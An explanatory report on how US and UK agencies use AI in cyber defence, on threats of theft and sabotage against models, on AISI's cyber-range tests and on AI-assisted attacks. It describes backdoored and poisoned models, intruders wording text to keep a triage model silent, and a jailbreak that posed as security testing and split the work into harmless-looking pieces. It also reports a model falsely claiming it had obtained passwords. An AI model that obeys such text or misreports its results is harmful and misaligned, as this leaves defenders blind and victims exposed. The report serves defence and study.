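# AI in government cyber defence, and the theft and sabotage of AI systems by foreign states

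## Who defends national networks, and what could an enemy do to their AI?

Government cyber defence means keeping intruders out of the computer networks a state depends on. Some belong to ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, others to private firms that run power grids, waterworks or banks. In the United States and the United Kingdom, intelligence and security agencies do much of this work, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search software for flaws, detect intruders and respond to them. The AI is also a target. A foreign state that copies a leading model gets it for far less than the developer spent, and one that tampers with a model can mislead whoever relies on it. Outsiders learn about most of this from the agencies' own statements or from officials who speak to reporters anonymously, so they have to take much of it on trust.

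### The American agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign computers. It also protects the encryption and classified networks that the US government uses for its own secrets. President Harry Truman formed the agency in 1952, and it belongs to the Defense Department, according to TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?* Its exact size isn't public, but Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report, gives an estimate of more than 30,000 people, which would make it bigger than the CIA.

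The two jobs can conflict. An NSA analyst who finds a flaw in a widely used program can tell the maker, which protects Americans along with everyone else, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy.

U.S. Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, shares the NSA's campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. Gen. Joshua Rudd, whom the Senate confirmed in March 2026, heads both organisations and answers to both the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reported that the command raised its budget request for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. The command argued that operators need to work through large volumes of data and react to threats faster than people can alone. Because these figures are requests,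 they are better evidence of what the command wants than of its current capabilities.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for civilian networks. It helps federal departments outside defence and intelligence protect themselves, and it advises the companies that run critical infrastructure, though it mostly cannot give those companies orders. In November 2026, senators questioned the president's nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and staff. On the same day, officials announced the replacement of the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House and works closely with CISA, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

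The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates intrusions as crimes and looks for foreign spies inside the United States. Unlike the NSA's staff, its agents can make arrests. If an engineer at an AI company sold trade secrets to a foreign government, the FBI would investigate.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is by far the smallest of these bodies. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, and was the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it in June 2025. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of whether their models could help with hacking, biological threats or chemical weapons. It also examines adversaries' models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.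 Slides by NIST (2026) list protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's focus areas.

That is a lot to ask of CAISI, which has about $10 million a year and little continuity in its leadership. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported in July that one head left within a week in 2026 and the next after three months. The White House also did not list CAISI as a participant in Gold Eagle, its initiative to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies.

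CAISI's name has changed again, and its own site now calls it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This is presumably because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", including on their websites. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text of the order. Almost everything written about the centre before October 2026 calls it CAISI.

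### Their British counterparts

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British equivalent of the NSA and has the same double role. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does most of the defensive work. The centre deals openly with companies and the public, publishes advice and helps victims of serious attacks. It received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to its 2026 review and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK.

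The AI Security Institute (AISI) does for Britain roughly what CAISI does for the United States, on a much larger budget. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in November 2023. According to a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, it has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, and its experts work on tricking chatbots into giving out dangerous instructions. They have found serious gaps in every leading model they have tested. When the American company Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

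AISI has no regulatory power, however, and developers do not tell it how they train their top models. It also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders see just part of its evidence.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre helps departments share what they know and respond together, since a flaw or an intrusion often affects several of them at once. The NCSC is also piloting a National Cyber Coordination Function with partners.

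### What a model consists of

The AI models that concern these agencies are very large mathematical functions that take in text and compute what text should come out. A model's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, which are random at the start of training. The developer's software shows the model a passage from the training data (books, web pages, computer code), has it predict the next piece of text, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the model produces useful answers. The weights and the code to run them together make up the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the moment.

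Expensive training produces a file of weights, which can leak. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads code, so a tampered model may look just like a clean one.

Some developers publish their models' weights. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private and let customers query the model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a question over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and the customer receives only the answer.

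An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out a sequence of actions with software tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. In a network under attack, an agent might retrieve the login records that triggered an alarm, find that one account signed in from two countries within an hour, and lock the account. The agent needs permission to read records and lock accounts, and an attacker who can direct the agent can use those permissions too.

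### One flaw, from discovery to fix

Suppose a company sells a document portal that forty government departments use to share reports. A user asks for a report by name, and the portal looks for it in a folder of reports. The programmer made a common mistake and forgot that a name can contain "../", which tells a computer to go up one folder. A visitor who types the right string of dots and slashes can leave the reports folder and fetch the file of passwords.

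The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. While the company doesn't know about it, it is also a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to prepare a fix. An attacker who finds it might write an exploit, in this case a short program that sends the malicious request to every such portal on the internet and collects the passwords.

Suppose a friendly researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does and tells the company privately. The company adds a few lines so that the portal refuses any name that leads out of the folder, and sends the new version to its customers as a patch. In one way, the patch increases the danger to departments that have not yet installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, see which lines changed and work out the flaw.

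Installing every patch immediately is risky because patches can break systems. On 17 November 2026 the NSA's top-secret internal network, NSANet, went down. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, connected the failure to patches for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Some systems did not restart after the update. AI tools had reportedly helped researchers find those flaws, according to Soha's *Mạng tuyệt mật của Mỹ bất ngờ tê liệt*, a Vietnamese report that draws on CNN. Officials said that they had no evidence of an attack and that essential work continued. Thanh Niên's *Sự cố tại NSA làm gián đoạn hoạt động tình báo* reported that staff at the NSA's centre in Georgia could not use the network to reach colleagues in the Middle East and had to use other channels. The Wall Street Journal attributed a run of outages at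 banks, airlines and federal agencies that autumn to patches for flaws discovered by AI.

Most successful attacks on British organisations still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials or tricking people, according to techUK, citing the NCSC. Installing the fix on every machine is usually the slow part, so AI that only finds vulnerabilities faster adds to the backlog of fixes waiting to be installed.

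### What an enemy could want

Security people begin with a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. They usually sort harm by whether it affects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has altered the thing) or availability (it works when needed). NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* applies the same headings to AI. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, while sabotage is a loss of integrity or availability.

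| Asset | Theft | Sabotage | Likeliest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying the file and running the model elsewhere | Altering the numbers to plant a backdoor | States, often with an insider's help |
| Know-how: training methods, code, unpublished results | Recruiting staff or reading internal documents | Slipping errors into the training software | States and insiders |
| Training data | Copying private or classified records | Planting material that changes how the model behaves (data poisoning) | States; criminals for records they can sell |
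| Access: accounts, keys, the API | Using stolen keys, or training a rival model on the answers (distillation) | Locking out real users, or steering an agent with false instructions | Criminals and states |
| Running service | Reading users' questions and the model's replies | Knocking the service offline, or swapping in a tampered model | States and criminals |

No public count of cases shows which attackers are most likely to try what, so motive is the best guide. States have patience and money, and they may want to steal a model for its abilities or weaken one their opponent uses. Criminals look for something to sell or hold to ransom. Insiders already have the passes and passwords that everyone else has to steal, and they may be working for a state, a gang or themselves. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights on five levels, based on how capable an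 attacker each level should withstand.

Theft and sabotage also differ in how a victim would find out. A thief who copies weights leaves the original working, so the owner may never notice. An attack that takes a service offline is obvious within minutes. Corrupting a model is a worse kind of sabotage for a defender, because it works only while it stays hidden. If an agency used a model to sort intrusion alarms, and an enemy had trained that model to treat one pattern of traffic as harmless, the model could pass every test the agency thought of, and the enemy's hackers would get in undetected.

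### The NSA's AI Security Center

On 28 September 2023, Gen. Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced an AI Security Center at the NSA (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). An NSA study had just identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to a news report excerpted by the security technologist Schneier in *NSA AI Security Center* (2023). Nakasone defined the task as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Government Technology, *US Spy Agency to Create AI Security Center, Official Announces*). Poisoned data would make a system learn the wrong thing, a hijacked agent would do the wrong thing, and a model that leaks information would reveal it.

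The centre brought together AI security work that the NSA had previously done in separate places. Its best-known public output is advice, such as the joint guidance it released in May 2025 on securing the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. The guidance treats that data as part of the supply chain, as HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* explained. Such advice is useful, but it gives little indication of whether the centre has ever caught anyone stealing or corrupting a model.

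The centre, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, is still part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency works with private industry. It may not stay there. In September 2026 Rudd began replacing the NSA's directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. A former official expected all five to be fully working by January. Matishak (2026) relied on unnamed sources for this in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, and they could not say what would happen to the Collaboration Center. An AI security office could plausibly be placed under either cybersecurity or AI.

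The limits of the centre's remit probably matter more than its place in the organisation chart. Its job is to promote secure AI within national security systems and the defence industry, and it works through partnerships. But the weights of the frontier models are mostly on the computers of a few private companies. CAISI deals with those companies by voluntary agreement, and AISI cannot compel them either.

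## How well can AI models now break into networks?

Britain's AISI has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and its results are the best public evidence available. Its early tests were small capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a single program or machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. No model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

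An attack on a real organisation takes dozens of such steps in the right order. The intruder gets into one laptop, works out what else is on the network, steals a password, uses it to get into a server, and starts again from there. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can attack without harming anyone.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to get past the company's outer defences. The designers also deliberately left a route through the network.

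In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write), and AISI expected a bigger budget to raise the scores.

The company in The Last Ones has no security staff checking its logs, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

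The range soon became too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to say with much confidence that Mythos is better at it. But the newer Mythos also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

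AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though it's hard to know by how much, because the test set has only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

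### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a much harder test. AISI had spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The simulated network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows computers and accounts, for office work, network management and research. An intruder who controls the office group does not automatically control the research group. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive jobs, the computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and software on each machine looks for malicious activity. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the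 range, and the NCSC helped review its security design, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

Each model started on a machine loaded with common hacking tools, but had no login for the company's network. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research group. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores instead of the password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often log in with the hash alone. AISI gave the models no hints, and because it had not planted a route this time, it did not know whether one existed.

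GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

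The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five-hour figure in Engadget's headline is for the fastest run, which cost about $50.

AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones failed. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where a model could make considerable progress by recognising a weakness described in its training data.

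### How much Zero Energy proves

Part of the success came from AISI's mistake in configuring the range's router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They still had no passwords, but they could reach protected internal services without compromising the outward-facing machines, which a real attacker would have to do first. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one inside the network and one outside.

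The range also had no security team. Its protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated alerts or removed the intruder. GPT-6 Astra proceeded by experiment, and its median run lasted almost two days. On a watched network, each failed experiment would have given defenders a chance to catch it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations not to take the results as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

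AISI had to switch off one Windows protection, Credential Guard, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. Credential Guard keeps login secrets in a part of memory that even an intruder with administrator rights has trouble reading. The models' task was to obtain a login secret, so switching off this protection may have made some steps easier. The machines also lacked the latest security fixes.

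The developer's safeguards were also off. In the public versions of these models, OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to block requests for help with serious hacking, and the company can watch for customers who try. AISI disables the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. A state that stole the weights and ran the model on its own computers would have the same capabilities. The results overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal with a paid account, at least as long as the safeguards work.

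Other features of the test may have made it harder than attacking a real network. The simulated network had no careless employees or forgotten old servers, and Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many live ones. The model might also have done better with a person steering it or better software around it. On the other hand, most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security, and Zero Energy had none, so it's unclear how well the same methods would work against those organisations.

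In a separate test, Irregular, a company that assesses the security risks of AI models, asked models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

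### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems within hours. The claim remains unconfirmed, but if true, it would be more alarming than anything AISI has measured.

Warner's committee receives secret briefings, and the NSA has used Mythos, so some kind of official test is plausible. But his words could describe very different events. Classified networks usually have no direct connection to the internet, so somebody would probably have had to give the model a way in. Breaking into a system might mean taking full control of it or only gaining access to one ordinary user's account. It also matters whether anyone was trying to stop the model.

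AISI's results give a reason to doubt the strongest reading. That spring, one version of Mythos Preview failed in 7 of its 10 attempts to take over an unguarded network of 20 computers, and the other failed in 4 of 10, even though the network was built with a route for attackers to follow. By June Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5, which may have been better. But breaking into almost every classified system in the government would still be a big jump from those results.

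A weaker reading is easier to believe. Testers may have connected Mythos to some internal networks, where it quickly found old machines that nobody had patched because they seemed safe behind the outer defences. That would also be bad news, since a foreign spy who got past those defences could find them too.

### Who else will have these abilities

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A developer's controls can therefore keep an ability from attackers for at most roughly as long as open models lag behind the best private ones. In internal tests in 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks. The NCSC now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

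In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within a budget of 100 million tokens, it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The most serious outcome in that test is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models achieved it in an average of 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

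People with little skill may gain more from these capabilities than experts do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on request, so its user no longer needs to know how. RAND's researchers also saw one model use the progress another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. An organisation that does not fully clean up after an intrusion could therefore make the next one cheaper.

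### Attacks outside the laboratory

Hackers linked to states have used AI in real operations, though the public record so far is thin and often comes from companies that sell AI or security. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which it linked to the Russian group APT28. The attackers sent it from a hacked email account. Ordinary malware contains the commands it will run on the victim's computer, and security software can look for those. LameHug instead contained plain-language descriptions of its tasks. It sent these over the internet to an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba and ran the commands it got back.

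This was a clever way to hide, but the model made no important decisions because the human operators had scripted the whole sequence. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, called it "fairly primitive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug*. His team had already built something nearly identical in its lab.

The model had a much larger role in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained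 passwords that did not work.

Some security researchers fairly complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account. The percentage is especially hard to interpret, because choosing the targets might be a small share of the work and still matter most. But Anthropic could see the operators' conversations with its model, which outsiders could not, and the failures it admitted to make its account more believable.

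In a more recent case, the security company CrowdStrike said that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. "Support" could mean anything from writing emails to running the intrusion, and the count may include failed attacks. Still, a pace of more than 18 targets a day is what one would expect if agents were taking over work that had limited how many victims a team could handle at once.

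The evidence of AI use is weakest for the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Some of its online services were down for days in late 2026. Engadget called the attack "AI-powered" without giving evidence, and so far there are only indications that it was. The speed or size of an attack doesn't prove that AI was used, because criminals automated attacks long before language models existed.

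### What the agencies expect

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a rare joint warning. The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agency heads said that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Computer Weekly quotes the full passage in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*.

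Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* presented the agencies' sentence as a warning that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. The sentence itself is vaguer. It gives no probability and doesn't define what would count as a transformation, so it would be hard to prove wrong. The agencies were right within six months on the narrower point about expectations, when models defeated Zero Energy, which AISI had expected to withstand them.

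The NCSC's forecasts are more careful. Its November 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence and public sources. The centre thinks AI mostly scales up methods attackers already know. Its annual report, which covers the year to August 2026, describes AI as making attacks easier, faster and cheaper. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: the attacker exploited an internet-facing system, tricked someone with a fake message, used a real account, or got in through a remote-access service.

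That year, 337 of the attacks reported to the NCSC needed its support, and its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises. These figures cover attacks of every kind, so we can't use them to measure how much AI has added.

According to ITPro's summary of the NCSC's annual report, the NCSC judges it likely that AI-powered attacks will repeatedly hit British infrastructure in the next two years. The NCSC also judges that China likely intends to use AI against critical services, and that it is better placed to do so than any other state. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" by convention means a probability of roughly 55 to 75%. If the NCSC used the word in that sense, it left a substantial chance of being wrong.

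Haigh was less precise in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), his response to the Zero Energy results. He wrote that the newest models may be able to break into a share of British companies' networks without human help, and called this "perhaps likely". This is a modest claim, because the share could be small and many of those networks have poor security.

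The recorded attacks fit the view that AI mostly scales up known methods. Zero Energy gives reason to doubt that this will stay true until 2028, because the models in it devised techniques that nobody had given them. The NCSC itself now tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

For now, the NCSC's advice to defenders is mostly familiar, but with shorter deadlines. It advises them to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, replace machines they cannot patch, and watch continuously for intruders. It also wants them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. That will be difficult for any organisation that has to test patches first, and the NSA's outage in November shows why testing is needed.

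## How do agencies use AI to detect and stop intrusions?

Zero Energy's protective software could raise an alert, but nobody was there to read it. On a well-run network, alerts go to a security operations centre, a team that watches for intruders and removes them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice of joint work with the NCSC, names three ways AI could help defenders: hardening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating suspicious activity, and automating the response. Hardening mostly means finding and fixing flaws, while detection and response deal with intruders who get in anyway.

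### From records to alarms

Suppose an intruder has stolen the password of a finance officer in a department that uses the document portal. At three in the morning the intruder signs in as her, searches for other servers and starts copying files from one she has never used.

All of this leaves records. The login server logs the account, the time and the internet address. Security software on each machine records which programs started, and network equipment records which machines exchanged data and how much. Agencies first copy these records to a central store, where an intruder who takes over one machine can't erase them.

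Collecting records can hold up a whole project. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says setting up a security operations centre is usually slow and often expensive. The organisation has to settle legal questions and policies before it exports data from live systems, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The records also reveal a good deal about the people who use the network, which raises privacy questions.

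Next, software picks out the few records that deserve attention. The older method uses signatures, descriptions of known attacks such as the address of a server that criminals use. Signatures are easy to check and rarely wrong, but an intruder with a valid password and a new server won't match any of them.

Anomaly detection software learns from past records what each account and machine usually does, then scores each new event by how unusual it is. If a finance officer has signed in during office hours for two years, a sign-in at three in the morning gets a high score, and contact with an unfamiliar server raises it further. The security team picks a threshold, and any event that scores above it sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also causes more false alarms, such as when a finance officer is working late on a budget.

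This kind of machine learning is decades older than today's language models. Its main weakness is false alarms, because most unusual activity is innocent. The software may also treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder was already on the network during the learning period.

### Why most alarms are false

A large government network might record 100 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones would still produce about 100,000 false alarms a day.

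Each day the detector catches 99 of the 100 malicious events. It also raises an alarm on 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 events, or about 100,000 false alarms. An analyst who opens an alert at random has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an intruder.

In general, if a network has N events, of which m are malicious, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is:

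d × m / (d × m + f × (N − m))

Harmless events outnumber malicious ones here by about a million to one, so small changes in the false-alarm rate matter far more than small changes in the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% produces one more true alert a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% removes 99,000 false alerts a day, leaving 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 1 in 11 alerts is real.

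The table shows how much work each rate would create if an analyst spent five minutes on every alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Eight-hour shifts of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% | about 1,040 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% | about 105 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% | about 11 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 99 | 50% | about 2 |

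The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the thing you are looking for is. Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, applied it to intrusion detection in 1999 and concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. A government buyer therefore learns very little from a company's claim of "99% detection" unless the buyer also knows how many false alarms the product would raise each day on a network like its own.

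### Linking alerts and sorting them

An intrusion usually consists of many events, which helps defenders because software can group alerts that involve the same account, machine or address and happen close together in time.

If the network has 100,000 machines and the 100,000 false alarms fall on them at random over the day, there would be only about 2,000 cases of a machine setting off two or more false alarms within the same hour, and fewer than 30 cases of three or more. An intruder who set off three alarms in an hour would stand out. In practice, this is less reliable because false alarms cluster, as when one badly configured backup program sets off the same alarm all night, and because a patient intruder can wait a day between steps.

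Linking events also lets the team set a stricter threshold, since it no longer has to catch every event. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and the detector has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing all of them is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. This assumes that the chances of noticing each step are independent, which they won't be if the intruder uses a real account and imitates its owner throughout.

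The remaining alerts need triage, which means sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are. A language model can help because it can read, which older detectors can't. An agent with the right permissions could investigate the alerts about the finance officer by checking her calendar, looking for a note that the IT department was moving files that night, and examining the commands that ran on the server. It could then write a short summary with a recommendation. A human analyst would check much the same things, but more slowly.

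A model that triages alerts acts as a second filter, with errors of its own. For example, a model that dismissed 99% of false alerts and kept 95% of real ones would reduce 100,000 false and 99 real alerts to 1,000 false and 94 real ones. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to review, but the model would have discarded five real ones, and probably nobody would look at them again. An agency would struggle to measure that loss, because it rarely knows how many intrusions it missed.

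The false alarms that reach the model already looked suspicious, so it needs new information to distinguish them from real intrusions. Checking the same sign-in time and address again would not help much. Some of what the model reads, such as file names and emails, may come from the intruder, who can word it to try to stop the model from raising an alarm.

### Cutting off the intruder

Once the team believes an alert, it has to contain the intruder. It can revoke the finance officer's account by blocking new sign-ins and cancelling open sessions, because a new password does not always log out someone who is already signed in. It can cut off the server from everything except the security team's connection, so the team can examine it while it is still running. It can also block an address for the whole organisation or disconnect part of the network.

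An agent could do any of these within seconds, but whether it should depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If 1 alert in 11 is real, automatic isolation cuts off about ten uncompromised machines for every compromised one. It is worthwhile only if stopping an intrusion prevents more than ten times the harm that a mistaken cut-off causes. That is probably true for an employee's laptop at night, but may not be for a server that controls pumps at a waterworks. If only 1 alert in 1,000 were real, the harm prevented would have to be about a thousand times greater than the harm caused, and very few automatic actions would be worthwhile.

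Chismon opens NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) by quoting the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." Defenders need permission from everyone whose systems might break, whereas attackers need a working exploit and a way to stay hidden. Chismon therefore expects the threat from AI attacks to grow, and thinks autonomous defence may struggle to keep up unless defenders approach it differently.

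Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this understates the attackers' problems. An attacker's agent might scan the wrong target or leave evidence that identifies its operator, who could then go to prison. A defender whose agent breaks something faces an awkward review or perhaps a lawsuit, as Krell argued in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*. His point holds for criminals but applies less to hackers who work for a state and live where no one will arrest them.

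### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government wants to connect these steps across the country. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced a "national cyber shield" in April 2026. The following month GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had developed a blueprint for it. The system is meant to protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, and to be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

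The NCSC said in a blog post on 7 July that it plans to use pairs of AI agents. Red agents would probe systems for weaknesses, and blue agents would defend those systems in real time. The names come from a common security exercise in which a red team attacks an organisation with its permission and a blue team defends it.

Red agents could also help with the measurement problem. The owner knows which events a red agent caused, so it can count how many of them the blue agent detected. This would give a real detection rate, though only for the kinds of attack the red agent tries.

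Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* and Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) both list the six functions that the NCSC thinks the system needs:

1. Agents reliable and explainable enough that an owner can let them make significant changes to live systems.
2. Federation, in which separate organisations run their own agents and the agents can communicate securely.
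3. Automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, at a scale that people could not manage.
4. Sharing of findings between organisations, so that all of them can detect and contain the same intruder.
5. Automated scanning of important British internet addresses, to show how exposed the country is.
6. Automated action across the country, such as blocking domains known to be malicious.

The fourth function is the main reason to build a national system instead of many separate ones. If a hospital's agent caught an intruder sending data to an unfamiliar server, it could pass on the server's address, and a water company's agent could search its own records for that address within seconds. An event that looks only slightly odd on one network is much more suspicious when it appears on five others the same day. But a false alarm would spread just as quickly and, combined with the sixth function,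 could cut the whole country off from a harmless website.

It isn't entirely clear who would control the AI agents in Britain's planned Cyber Shield. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reported that the organisations that own the infrastructure would control them. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running "national-level" cyber ops* emphasised the part of the plan in which agents run national operations on the country's behalf. The fuller version in Computer Weekly allows for both, with the agents working within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators.

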